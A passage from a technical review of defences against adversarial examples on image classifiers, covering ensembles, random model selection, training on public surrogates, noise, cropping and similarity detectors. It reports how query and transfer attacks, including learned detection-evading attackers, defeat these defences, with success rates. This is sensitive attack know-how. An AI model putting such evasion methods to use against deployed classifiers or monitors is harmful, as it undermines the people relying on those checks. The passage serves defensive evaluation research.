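of the inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, the majority also fails on 30%, and the operator runs three models for no benefit. A vote can even do harm. If failures always came in pairs, the 90 failures per 100 inputs would fall on 45 inputs, and the majority would be wrong on all 45.

With 11 independent members, the failure rate drops to 7.8%. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate falls exponentially as independent members are added, and derives similar bounds for correlated members. But voting only helps if each member is right more than half the time. If three independent models each fail on 60% of attacked inputs, their majority vote fails on 64.8%. Standard classifiers usually fail on far more than 60% of inputs under a strong attack.

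Ensemble members are also unlikely to fail independently, since transfer attacks work because models share weaknesses. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a standard white-box attack on an ensemble whose members shared one architecture found adversarial examples that fooled every member. Mixing robust and standard members can also backfire, as it did when Djilani and colleagues tested a combined model against transfer attacks.

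The 21.6% figure also applies only to one fixed alteration per picture. A query attacker sees only the combined answer and can search the ensemble as if it were a single model. If the attacker tried five alterations of each picture with independent results, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.784⁵, or 70%, of the pictures. A real search can succeed more often, because the attacker can use each answer to choose the next alteration.

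An attacker can also exploit score averaging by concentrating on one member of the ensemble, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) describe in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. If two members favour "dog" by a logit margin of 2 and the third favours "cat" by 5, the average favours "cat" by a third of a point, although a majority vote would still return "dog".

### Training the members to differ

Developers can train an ensemble's members to fail on different inputs. Early versions of this idea included GAL, which pushed the members' gradients apart, and ADP, which made the members disagree about the classes ranked below the top one. Stronger attacks later broke these early versions, according to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022).

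*DVERGE* (2020) uses the members to train each other. The developer takes a dog photograph and alters it slightly until the internal signals of member j resemble those for a picture of something else. Every other member then learns to keep answering "dog". *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the loss for member i, which in simplified notation is

Σ over j ≠ i of CE( hᵢ(x̃ⱼ), y )

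where x̃ⱼ is the picture altered against member j, y is its original label and CE is cross-entropy. This is close to adversarial training, except that the adversarial examples come from the other members.

*TRS* (2021) adds a penalty for every pair of members. The penalty grows with the cosine of the angle between their gradients and with the length of the gradients. A linear approximation shows why both matter. If an attacker moves a picture a distance μ along the gradient of model 1, the loss of model 2 rises by

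μ · ‖g₂‖ · cos θ

where g₂ is the gradient of model 2 and θ is the angle between the two gradients. Shorter gradients or a wider angle both reduce the effect on model 2.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) found that making each member of an ensemble smoother, so that its output changes less for a given change of input, improved the members individually but also made them more alike. Attacks then transferred between them more often. The paper also proposes LOTOS, a training method that keeps the members more diverse and reduces this transfer.

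*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) contains the most demanding comparison of DVERGE and TRS. The researchers prepared transfer attacks on 24 public models with 11 algorithms, giving 264 combinations, and reported accuracy under the most effective one. Both ensembles were also adversarially trained.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, best transfer attack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, best transfer attack |
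|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| One adversarially trained model | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| DVERGE | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. DVERGE's designers built it for CIFAR-10, and Sitawarin and colleagues found it hard to train on anything else. TRS beat the single model by six points on CIFAR-100 but trailed it slightly on CIFAR-10. Diversity training therefore added little to adversarial training in this test, even though these ensembles were designed to resist transfer attacks.

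Newer methods pursue the same goal. *DRIFT* (2025) trains several input filters to have different gradients, and reports that attacks prepared on one filter rarely work on another. This result doesn't show how well the system would resist a query attacker, who gets answers from the whole system. *CEAR* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to each member of an ensemble and certifies a radius for the combined answer.

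### "Ensemble everything everywhere" and its re-evaluation

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built an ensemble inside one network. The network receives the picture at four resolutions at once, each with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each make a prediction, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers at dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that no single classifier can dominate the result. It shifts each classifier's scores so that the highest is zero, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across classifiers is zero, and finally takes a high score for each class, but not the highest.

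They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, measured under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Adding simple adversarial training raised these figures to about 78% and 51%, which would have been records.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it with full access. The public version started from a lower figure on CIFAR-10 than the 72% in the original defence paper. In the table, AutoAttack and PGD with 500 steps are separate attacks. The next three rows each add a change to the PGD attack, and the last row combines their two best attacks.

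| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Prepared on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while preparing the PGD attack lowered accuracy more than the other two changes to the attack did, on both collections. CrossMax had mainly been hiding useful gradients, and adversarial examples made without it still worked when it was restored. This casts doubt on another of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's results, in which CrossMax gave an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet-18s 17 times the robust accuracy of standard averaging at a budget of 6/255. Zhang and colleagues did not retest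 that ensemble.

The first version of the re-evaluation mistakenly allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. They are approximate because they rest on 100 pictures per collection, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be chance. The attackers used gradients, so the results don't show how many queries a black-box attacker would need. Attacks within the budget can succeed on about 88% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the defence otherwise classifies correctly, and a stronger attack might succeed on more.

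### Choosing a model at random

A random ensemble that runs one member per query needs no more compute per query than a single model, but an attacker may need to fool only one member. With the three independent models from the earlier example, at least one fails on 1 − 0.7³, or 65.7%, of attacked inputs. An attacker who resubmits the same picture until the service picks that member succeeds on all of these, compared with 21.6% against a majority vote. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* raises this objection to random defences, although an attacker who has to avoid a similarity detector may not be able to resubmit freely.

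Early white-box tests made random ensembles look strong. One training method produced pairs of models that appeared about 15 percentage points more robust on CIFAR-10 than a single adversarially trained model. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that these tests overstated the pairs' robustness because the attack followed the average of the members' gradients. If one member is vulnerable to a change in one direction and the other to the opposite change, the average is close to zero and the attack stalls, although a step either way would fool the service half the time. They designed an attack that works on the members one after another, and the pairs were less robust to it than the single model on all five architectures in their main comparison.

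Training for diverse gradients makes this kind of error more likely. A query attacker who averages repeated answers also follows the average gradient, so black-box tests of random ensembles could be misleading in the same way. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived conditions under which random ensembles do help and proposed a training method based on them.

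*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) reports the largest gain against a query attack. Each model in the ensemble receives the image with the pixels inside every 16-by-16 block shuffled in a secret order specific to that model. The service runs all the models and averages at least three of their outputs, chosen at random. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the Square attack, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

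| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Square | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average of four | 98.27% | 1.54% | 79.82% | 7.37% |
| Random three or four of four | 98.20% | 76.50% | 79.75% | 67.01% |
| Random three to five of five | 98.23% | 80.08% | – | – |

The fixed and random ensembles of four have the same design, so almost all the protection comes from the random selection. Square found adversarial examples for nearly every CIFAR-10 picture when the ensemble was fixed. The paper reports no test in which the attacker averaged repeated answers, although averaging greatly weakened random noise as a defence against Square. Averaging might also work well here, because four members allow only five possible selections, so each picture can produce only five different sets of scores.

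The design also depends on keeping its four shuffling keys secret. In a white-box test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.22% when the attacker had none of the keys, 95.65% with one and 27.86% with two.

More recent evidence is limited. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, trained ten small classifiers on different subsets of the input features and used about three of the classifiers, chosen at random, for each query. A hard-label attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original classifier, 35.63% against all ten classifiers together and 32.49% with random selection, so most of the protection came from parts of the design other than random selection. The data were 600 artificial points with ten features each, half of them in the class that the attacker starts from. Even if the attack ran on all 300, the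 three-point difference between using all ten classifiers and selecting at random could easily be chance. Random selection seemed to slow the attack, raising the share of cases that took more queries than attacking the original classifier from 65.5% to 78.1%.

An operator can also change the models over time. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) combines the decisions of a pool of models and periodically updates the pool, so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. This could hinder an attack that has to wait days for a detector to clear its history, but an adversarial example already made on the old models may transfer to the new ones.

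### Attacks that need few or no trial queries

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) strictly defines a transfer attack as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing the adversarial example. The target may see only the finished picture, and similarity detection and small input noise would then have little effect.

The model on which the attacker prepares the attack is called a surrogate, and the choice of surrogate affects how well the attack works. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models make better surrogates, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, on average, surrogates work better when they and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Djilani and colleagues found much the same pattern. An operator may therefore gain something by not disclosing whether the model has adversarial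 training, although an attacker can try one picture prepared on each kind of surrogate.

Attackers can also craft one adversarial image using several surrogate models. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that using more surrogates, and more varied ones, raised the success rate but could not guarantee evasion if the defender had substantial computing resources.

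### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, adversarial training on ImageNet with many attack steps per picture required too much computation, so developers used one step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that models trained this way learned to make the one-step attack fail without becoming robust. A one-step attack using their Inception v3 model's own gradients caused it to misclassify 26.6% of pictures. The error rate rose to 36.3% when the attack used gradients from a different, undefended model. The attack worked better with less access to the defended model because that model's own gradients had become misleading.

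Their solution was to take some of the adversarial examples from other models whose weights stayed fixed. The model in training cannot make those examples weaker by distorting its own gradients. They then tested the result with attacks prepared on models that had played no part in training, at a budget of about 16 steps:

| Model | Training | Error without an attack | Error under the worst transfer attack |
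|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble adversarial | 24.2% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The Inception ResNet v2 model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy pictures. Such averages can be misleading, as the eventual winner also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly changed images before passing them to Tramèr and colleagues' model, and was at least 53.6% accurate under every attack.

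Ensemble adversarial training gave no robustness to multi-step white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues left query attacks to future work, but they expected that an attacker who saw the model's confidence scores could estimate its gradients and fool it.

### Training against public surrogates

PubDef, the defence that Sitawarin and colleagues proposed in 2023, brings this approach up to date. They argue that most attackers will download a public model and prepare the attack on that. Before training, the developer generates adversarial examples on a few public models, and the new model then learns from both ordinary and altered pictures:

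L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ · L(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is the picture altered on surrogate i and πᵢ is the weight for that surrogate. Picking one surrogate at random in each training step worked about as well as any other method. The altered pictures never change, so the developer can generate them once. Fifty rounds of training took about half as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

Against the strongest of the 264 transfer attacks, PubDef kept 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.8% on CIFAR-100, well above all the defences in the earlier comparison. On ImageNet it kept 63.0%, against 36.2% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Clean accuracy was 96.1% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as without a defence, and 78.6% on ImageNet, about two points lower than without one.

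Training used only three or four of the 264 attacks. Accuracy under the others was at most 1.8 points lower on the two CIFAR datasets and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet. The kind of surrogate mattered more than the number. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues used one standard model, two with adversarial training in different norms and one trained to withstand ordinary image corruption. Leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered accuracy by 31.7 points, whereas training on all 24 public models raised it by only about one point compared with training on four.

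Training one model against all four surrogates worked much better than choosing at random among four models, each trained against one surrogate. The single model kept more than 90% accuracy against each surrogate. The four separate models would average 73.0% if both the defender and the attacker chose at random in the best possible proportions.

An attacker with enough data can train a private surrogate, which PubDef's tests did not cover. Research on deepfake detection suggests caution about conditions a defence was not trained for. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that training on more varied attacks and surrogates made detectors more robust on familiar data, but the gains were less reliable on other datasets, and the training sometimes made detectors worse there.

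PubDef also relies on another defence, such as similarity detection, to stop query attacks. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to zero, so adversarial examples exist for practically every image. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack cut PubDef's accuracy to 55.2% with 100 queries and 8.8% with 1,000, while an adversarially trained model kept 67.3% accuracy after 1,000. An attacker who evades the detector could therefore defeat PubDef with an ordinary query attack. Adding random noise of 0.02 to each input raised PubDef's accuracy after 1,000 queries to 79.8%, but lowered its clean accuracy to 88.9%.

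## Combining defences, with and without detection

PubDef resists transfer attacks but query attacks defeat it quickly, and adding noise to its inputs removed much of that weakness. Operators can combine other defences in the same way. Similarity detection looks like it would combine well with any defence that limits what an attacker learns from each answer. It is less clear how much protection the two would give together, because evading the detector changes the queries an attacker sends to the other defence.

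### How evasion changes an attack on a random defence

Suppose the service adds fresh noise of 0.02 to every query and also runs a similarity detector. By the formula given earlier for random input changes, an attacker with a step size of 0.01 needs about eight pairs of queries to see whether one change helps. The attacker sends the same two pictures eight times each, so 14 of the 16 queries are exact copies. A detector that rejects copies would leave the attacker with one pair, which gives the wrong result 39% of the time. AdvQDet would instead return its stored answer, so all eight answers for a picture would be the same and averaging them would not reduce the noise. Resubmitting a failed picture in the hope of a lucky result would also fail until the detector cleared its history.

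But evading a detector generally requires queries that are further apart, and noise hides large differences less well than small ones. If the attacker had to increase the step size from 0.01 to 0.05, a single pair of queries would give the wrong result only 16% of the time. The attacker would then have little need to repeat queries, so the detector's ability to catch repeats would matter less.

These two effects oppose each other, and the calculation does not show which is larger. An attacker can average the answers to many different pictures, and a detector may fail to connect those pictures. Larger steps also eventually stop helping because the margin curves. When Qin and colleagues raised the Square attack's size setting from 0.3 to 0.5, the average number of queries doubled. Two pictures can also differ in ways that give the attacker no information about the margin, and the extra distance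 then only adds noise to the attacker's comparison.

### AdvQDet with random cropping

The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 re-evaluation of AdvQDet, in which Ali and colleagues added random cropping and then repeated the DazzlePatch attack. They used the same 200 ImageNet pictures and 700 queries per run. Success rates are again cumulative over runs.

| Largest ε used | Runs | Attack success, AdvQDet alone | Attack success, with cropping | Detection rate, AdvQDet alone | Detection rate, with cropping |
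|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 11.0% | 40.6% | 55.9% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 34.5% | 20.0% | 42.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 21.5% | 54.7% | 69.0% |
| 0.07 | 16 | 54.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% | 68.0% |
| 0.09 | 22 | 75.5% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

At a budget of 0.05, cropping cut the attack's success by nearly half, whether the attacker made one run or ten. On the first run, the attack succeeded on 42 pictures without cropping and 22 with it, a difference too large to put down to chance. After 22 runs and two budget increases, the reduction was about a third, and the attack still succeeded on 98 of the 200 pictures.

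Much of the benefit may come from the detector. Ali and colleagues explain that cropping partly undoes what makes the attack's queries look different from each other, so AdvQDet recognises more of them. In the first run, the number of unflagged queries fell from about 416 to 309. Cropping probably also made the answers to those 309 queries less reliable. But Ali and colleagues didn't test cropping with the detector switched off, so the result doesn't show how much it would protect a service whose detector had failed completely.

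Ali and colleagues then strengthened the attack by allowing 5,000 queries, averaging 20 answers at each step instead of 3, and adjusting other settings. First-run success at 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%, and the detector flagged only 16.9% of the queries. Cropping had restored detection only against an attack that wasn't adjusted for it. The higher detection rate was also easier to reverse than the lower success rate. The attacker now had about 4,150 unflagged queries, 13 times as many as before, but succeeded on only 12 more pictures.

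The number of steps helps to explain this small gain. If each run used its full allowance, the weaker attack took about 233 steps and the stronger one 250, so the stronger attack used most of its extra queries to measure each step more accurately. This is consistent with cropping also obscuring the effect of the attacker's changes. The result also shows that an attacker can average answers and avoid detection at the same time, for $5 to $7.50 per run at the rates cited earlier.

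With 200 pictures, the rise from 11% to 17% could partly be chance. Ali and colleagues report no result for the stronger attack against AdvQDet without cropping, so it is unknown how much cropping helps against that attack. They also don't report clean accuracy or false alarms for the combination.

The randomness can also go inside the detector. Lee and colleagues propose adding a secret random element to the rounding their detector uses to compare queries, which makes it harder for an attacker to find similar pictures that the detector treats as different. The classifier still receives the original picture, so ordinary answers don't change. But this strengthens only detection, so it doesn't hinder an attacker who still evades the detector.

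### Noise with adversarial training

Adversarial training and random noise can work together without a detector. Training removes some adversarial examples, and noise makes the others harder to find. An adversarially trained model also tolerates more noise before its labels change, so Qin and colleagues could use noise of 0.05 instead of 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, this raises the number of pairs needed from 8 to 50.

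They tested this pair with the same attacks, budgets and query limit as in their other noise tests, and again chose the step size and amount of averaging that worked best for each attack. The table gives attack success rates calculated from their failure rates.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, with noise added | ImageNet, adversarial training | ImageNet, with noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
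| NES | 19.3% | 15.8% | 27.6% | 13.6% |
| Bandit | 37.7% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 19.0% |
| SimBA | 36.5% | 8.8% | 34.9% | 4.7% |
| SignHunter | 52.4% | 26.3% | 71.1% | 36.8% |
| Square | 50.1% | 27.0% | 84.1% | 61.4% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 89.5% | 87.4% | 61.6% | 58.2% |

Adding noise helped against every attack, and the two defences together did better than either alone. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, though Qin and colleagues describe it as maintained. The total loss of accuracy from using both defences is larger, since an undefended ResNet-50 misclassifies about 25 in 100 ordinary ImageNet pictures and the model with both misclassifies about 42.

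As with noise alone, most of the adversarial examples remain. On ImageNet, an attacker with more queries or a better method than Square could therefore raise the success rate from the 61.4% in the table towards the 84.1% achieved without noise.

Square also lost the smallest share of its successes on ImageNet, about a quarter, whereas SimBA lost almost nine-tenths. This fits the concern that noise is less effective against widely spaced queries, because Square makes large changes at each step. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because NES lost the smallest share there even though its test patterns are faint.

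PNI, an older method, combines adversarial training with noise inside the network. On CIFAR-10 it had almost the same clean accuracy as Qin and colleagues' pair of defences, 87.2%, but the Square attack succeeded against it more often, 38.8% of the time. The underlying models were trained differently, so this doesn't prove that adding noise to the image works better than adding it inside the network. None of these tests included a similarity detector.

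### One evading attack against four defences

In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the same detection-evading, hard-label attack against several kinds of defence. The assisted version of the attack starts from changes prepared on a separate public network, so it is partly a transfer attack, while the unassisted version relies on queries alone.

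Hong and colleagues tested each defence separately. Blacklight was the detector, the input defence added noise of 0.02 to each picture, and the output defence added noise of 0.2 to the logits. They also tested TRADES models trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes. The attack searches for a small change but has no fixed perturbation budget, so the results need to be read together with the size of that change. Each pair of figures gives the assisted version first.

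| Defence | Collection | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average ℓ2 change | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 67.9% | 1.4% / 0.0% | 13.7 / 33.1 | 148 / 603 |
| Input noise | ImageNet | 67.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 14.0 / 32.2 | 154 / 603 |
| Output noise | ImageNet | 68.0% | 1.4% / 0.0% | 13.7 / 32.7 | 147 / 603 |
| TRADES, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 80.9% | 21.2% / 9.8% | 4.3 / 6.3 | 548 / 412 |
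| TRADES, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 59.2% | 20.4% / 0.0% | 6.1 / 8.2 | 809 / 461 |

If spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, the assisted attack's changes would move each colour value by about 9 steps, and the unassisted attack's by about 22. Most detector tests use a budget of 0.05, which allows 13 steps. Against the ℓ∞ TRADES model, the equivalent figures were about 20 and 29 steps, respectively.

Blacklight flagged none of the evading attack's queries. Input noise didn't stop the attack either, and its success rate still averaged 93% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on ImageNet. In the same study, noise reduced the average success rate of ordinary attacks from 92% to 30% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 25% on ImageNet. Across all datasets and models, adding noise made the evading attack's changes 4.2% smaller and reduced the number of queries it needed by 2.1%. Hong and colleagues explain that their method already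 allows for random variation, so adding more doesn't hinder it.

This supports the worry that an attack built to evade detection may also work well despite noise. Blacklight and input noise would probably both fail here, because the detector checks each picture before the service adds noise and so would receive much the same queries as it would without the noise. Hong and colleagues did not test that combination, though, and the attack might do worse under a strict ℓ∞ budget.

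On ImageNet, output noise cut the average success rate of ordinary hard-label attacks from 60% to 24%, but that of ordinary score-based attacks only from 72% to 62%. Hard-label attacks mostly operate near the decision boundary, where output noise, like input noise, can flip labels. Output noise did not affect the evading attack.

Only adversarial training left the model with appreciable accuracy. Hong and colleagues say the unassisted version of their attack reached 100% success against TRADES, but their results show this only for the ℓ2 model. The ℓ∞ model kept 9.8% accuracy against changes more than three times as large as the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 steps allows. These figures are little guide to how it would do within that budget, where the attack's maximum success rate should be much lower.

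Hong and colleagues also tried two defences aimed at their own attack. The first was a network trained to recognise noisy pictures. It detected 99% of them when the noise was very strong, but less than 1% at the level used in the tests above. The second was a network trained to remove noise from CIFAR-10 pictures before classification. Even when this network was trained for the right noise level, the share of pictures on which the attack could guarantee a 90% chance of success fell only from 91% to 88%. The average ℓ2 change rose from 13.0 to 15.4, but changes of either size would be obvious.

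### Learned attackers and defenders

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing an evading attack against detection and adversarial training together. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. One program adjusted the settings of an attack, and another adjusted a similarity detector. When the detector suspected an attack, the service returned the second most likely label instead of a refusal.

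The two targeted attacks were HSJA and BAGS, which searches for adversarial examples by hard-label trial and error. An attack succeeded if it reduced the ℓ2 change to 3 or less, equivalent to changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 14 steps. The table gives success rates over 100 attacks with up to 5,000 queries each, first for a standard model and then for an adversarially trained one.

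| Detector | Attacker | BAGS | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 5% / 4% | 100% / 100% |
| None | Learned | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Fixed threshold | Ordinary | 0% / 0% | 7% / 4% |
| Fixed threshold | Learned | 93% / 81% | 85% / 86% |
| Learned, then frozen | Learned | 30% / 9% | 2% / 1% |
| Still learning | Learned, best case for attacker | 5% / 1% | 23% / 12% |
| Blacklight | OARS | 1% / 1% | 50% / 72% |
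| Blacklight | Learned | 98% / 79% | 78% / 79% |

A detector with a fixed threshold stopped nearly all ordinary attacks, but a learned attacker evaded it most of the time. Testing a defence only against attacks that don't adapt can therefore be very misleading. When the detector also learned, the attacker's success rate fell to 23% or less on the standard model.

Adversarial training looks useless in the rows without a detector, partly because the threshold of 3 is so high. After 5,000 queries, ordinary HSJA had reduced its average change to 0.41 on the standard model and 0.75 on the adversarially trained one. Under the stricter ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers often use for CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model would probably have looked much better. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call adversarial training "a tax on the attacker", who has to make more queries or accept a larger change.

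That description doesn't fit every result. When OARS attacked Blacklight using HSJA, adding adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 50% to 72%, which is unlikely to be chance. One possible reason is that an adversarially trained model's margin curves less, which would make widely spaced queries more informative, but none of the experiments tested this. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same combination lowered the success rate from 46% to 17%.

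The results for the learned attacker against Blacklight also need some caution. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the paper lists the same success rate and average change for BAGS as for HSJA at each of the three query limits. This looks like a copying error, so at least one of the two 79% figures may be wrong.

The learned detector also protected best against attacks it had trained on. When trained on other attacks, it let OARS with HSJA succeed 50% of the time on the standard model, no better than Blacklight. Retraining it against OARS lowered this to 5%. The detectors reduced clean accuracy by about 0.4 points at most, while adversarial training lowered it from 91.7% to 87.8%.

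### Why success rates cannot be multiplied

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of pictures against a detector and on 30% against an adversarially trained model. Its success rate against both together would be the product, 12%, only if success against one defence were independent of success against the other.

Some pictures are easier to attack than others. Imagine that 20 pictures out of 100 lie so close to the decision boundary that the attack always succeeds, whichever defence is in place. The attack would then beat the detector on those 20 and on 20 of the other 80, and it would beat the trained model on the same 20 and on 10 of the other 80. Even if the defences worked independently on the other 80, the expected number of successes against both would be

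20 + 80 · (20/80) · (10/80) = 22.5

which is nearly twice the number from multiplication. The assumption that some pictures are easy under several defences is realistic. Standard Square beat AdvQDet only on pictures that it fooled with the first query, and the quickest successes of DPAttack on adversarially trained models took few queries as well.

Qin and colleagues' results allow a check on real data. The next table shows the product of the success rates for noise of 0.05 on a tuned model and for adversarial training, alongside the measured result for noise and adversarial training combined.

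| Attack and collection | Noise alone | Adversarial training alone | Product | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 15.8% |
| Bandit, CIFAR-10 | 15.9% | 37.7% | 6.0% | 10.9% |
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 62.2% | 50.1% | 31.2% | 27.0% |
| SignHunter, ImageNet | 65.2% | 71.1% | 46.4% | 36.8% |
| SimBA, ImageNet | 23.8% | 34.9% | 8.3% | 4.7% |

The product of the separate rates is too low for some attacks and too high for others. Two defences can reinforce each other, as when a detector blocks the repeated queries an attacker needs to cancel the other defence's noise. They can also interfere with each other. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to Blacklight made the OARS attack more successful than it was against Blacklight alone. No general formula for combining the separate rates can cover all these cases.

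Separate rates are also misleading because the attacker can change tactics. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied three combined defences, two of them made of parts designed to work together. An adaptive attacker beat all three with small changes to the images, and the paper concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls combining several neural networks into one defended system "extremely error-prone". Neither paper concerns similarity detection, but the same problem arises if a researcher tunes an attack against each layer and never against the whole service.

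### The missing experiment

No published test has run one detection-evading attack under the same conditions against each main fallback defence, both alone and paired with a strong detector. Liu and colleagues tested adversarial training and Blacklight separately, as did Hong and colleagues. Ali and colleagues tested cropping paired with a detector, but not cropping alone. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues varied both the fallback and the detector, but used only targeted attacks with a generous limit on how much the input could change.

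A better experiment would use the same images and classifier in four conditions: no defence, the detector alone, the fallback alone, and both. The fallbacks should include at least adversarial training, random noise, random cropping and label-only answers. AdvQDet would be the most useful detector, since attacks can now evade Blacklight fairly easily. Adversarial training should use the same budget as the attack.

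Separating cropping's two roles would require further tests. The researcher could send the cropped picture only to the detector, only to the classifier, or to both. If attack success fell mainly when the detector received the crop, restored detection would explain most of the benefit. If it fell mainly when the classifier received the crop, cropping would offer protection even when detection fails.

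The opposing effects of spacing and averaging should also be tested directly. A researcher could develop an attack that evades the detector, then switch the detector off and run the same attack against random noise. Comparing it with an ordinary attack that uses the same number of queries would show whether wider spacing helps or hurts the attack. Letting both attacks repeat queries, with the detector on and then off, would show how much protection comes from stopping the attacker from averaging the responses.

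The attacker would have to adapt to each complete system by tuning the step size, the amount of averaging and the evasion settings together, on pictures kept out of the final test. The limits should cover all queries sent, including flagged ones, and the number of times the attacker may wait for the query history to clear. An ordinary attack and a transfer attack should run under the same limits, since the evading attack won't always be the strongest.

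Ali and colleagues recommend five checks for detectors: false alarms, ℓ∞ budgets, random restarts, several realistic budgets and an attack designed to evade the detector. A test of combined defences should also measure clean accuracy with every layer switched on, and count false alarms on pictures that naturally look alike, such as traffic signs or video frames. Without the false-alarm count, an operator could achieve a low attack success rate by refusing many legitimate queries.

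The test would need more pictures than most of the tests described here used. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from 15% with reasonable confidence takes about 900 pictures per condition if each condition uses different pictures, and fewer if all conditions use the same ones. With 1,000 pictures and 5,000 queries per picture, one condition needs five million queries. This is feasible for an ordinary classifier, but DiffPure would take about 2.7 years on one processor at its original ImageNet speed of 17 seconds per picture. Testing purification would require a much faster version or a smaller, separate test.
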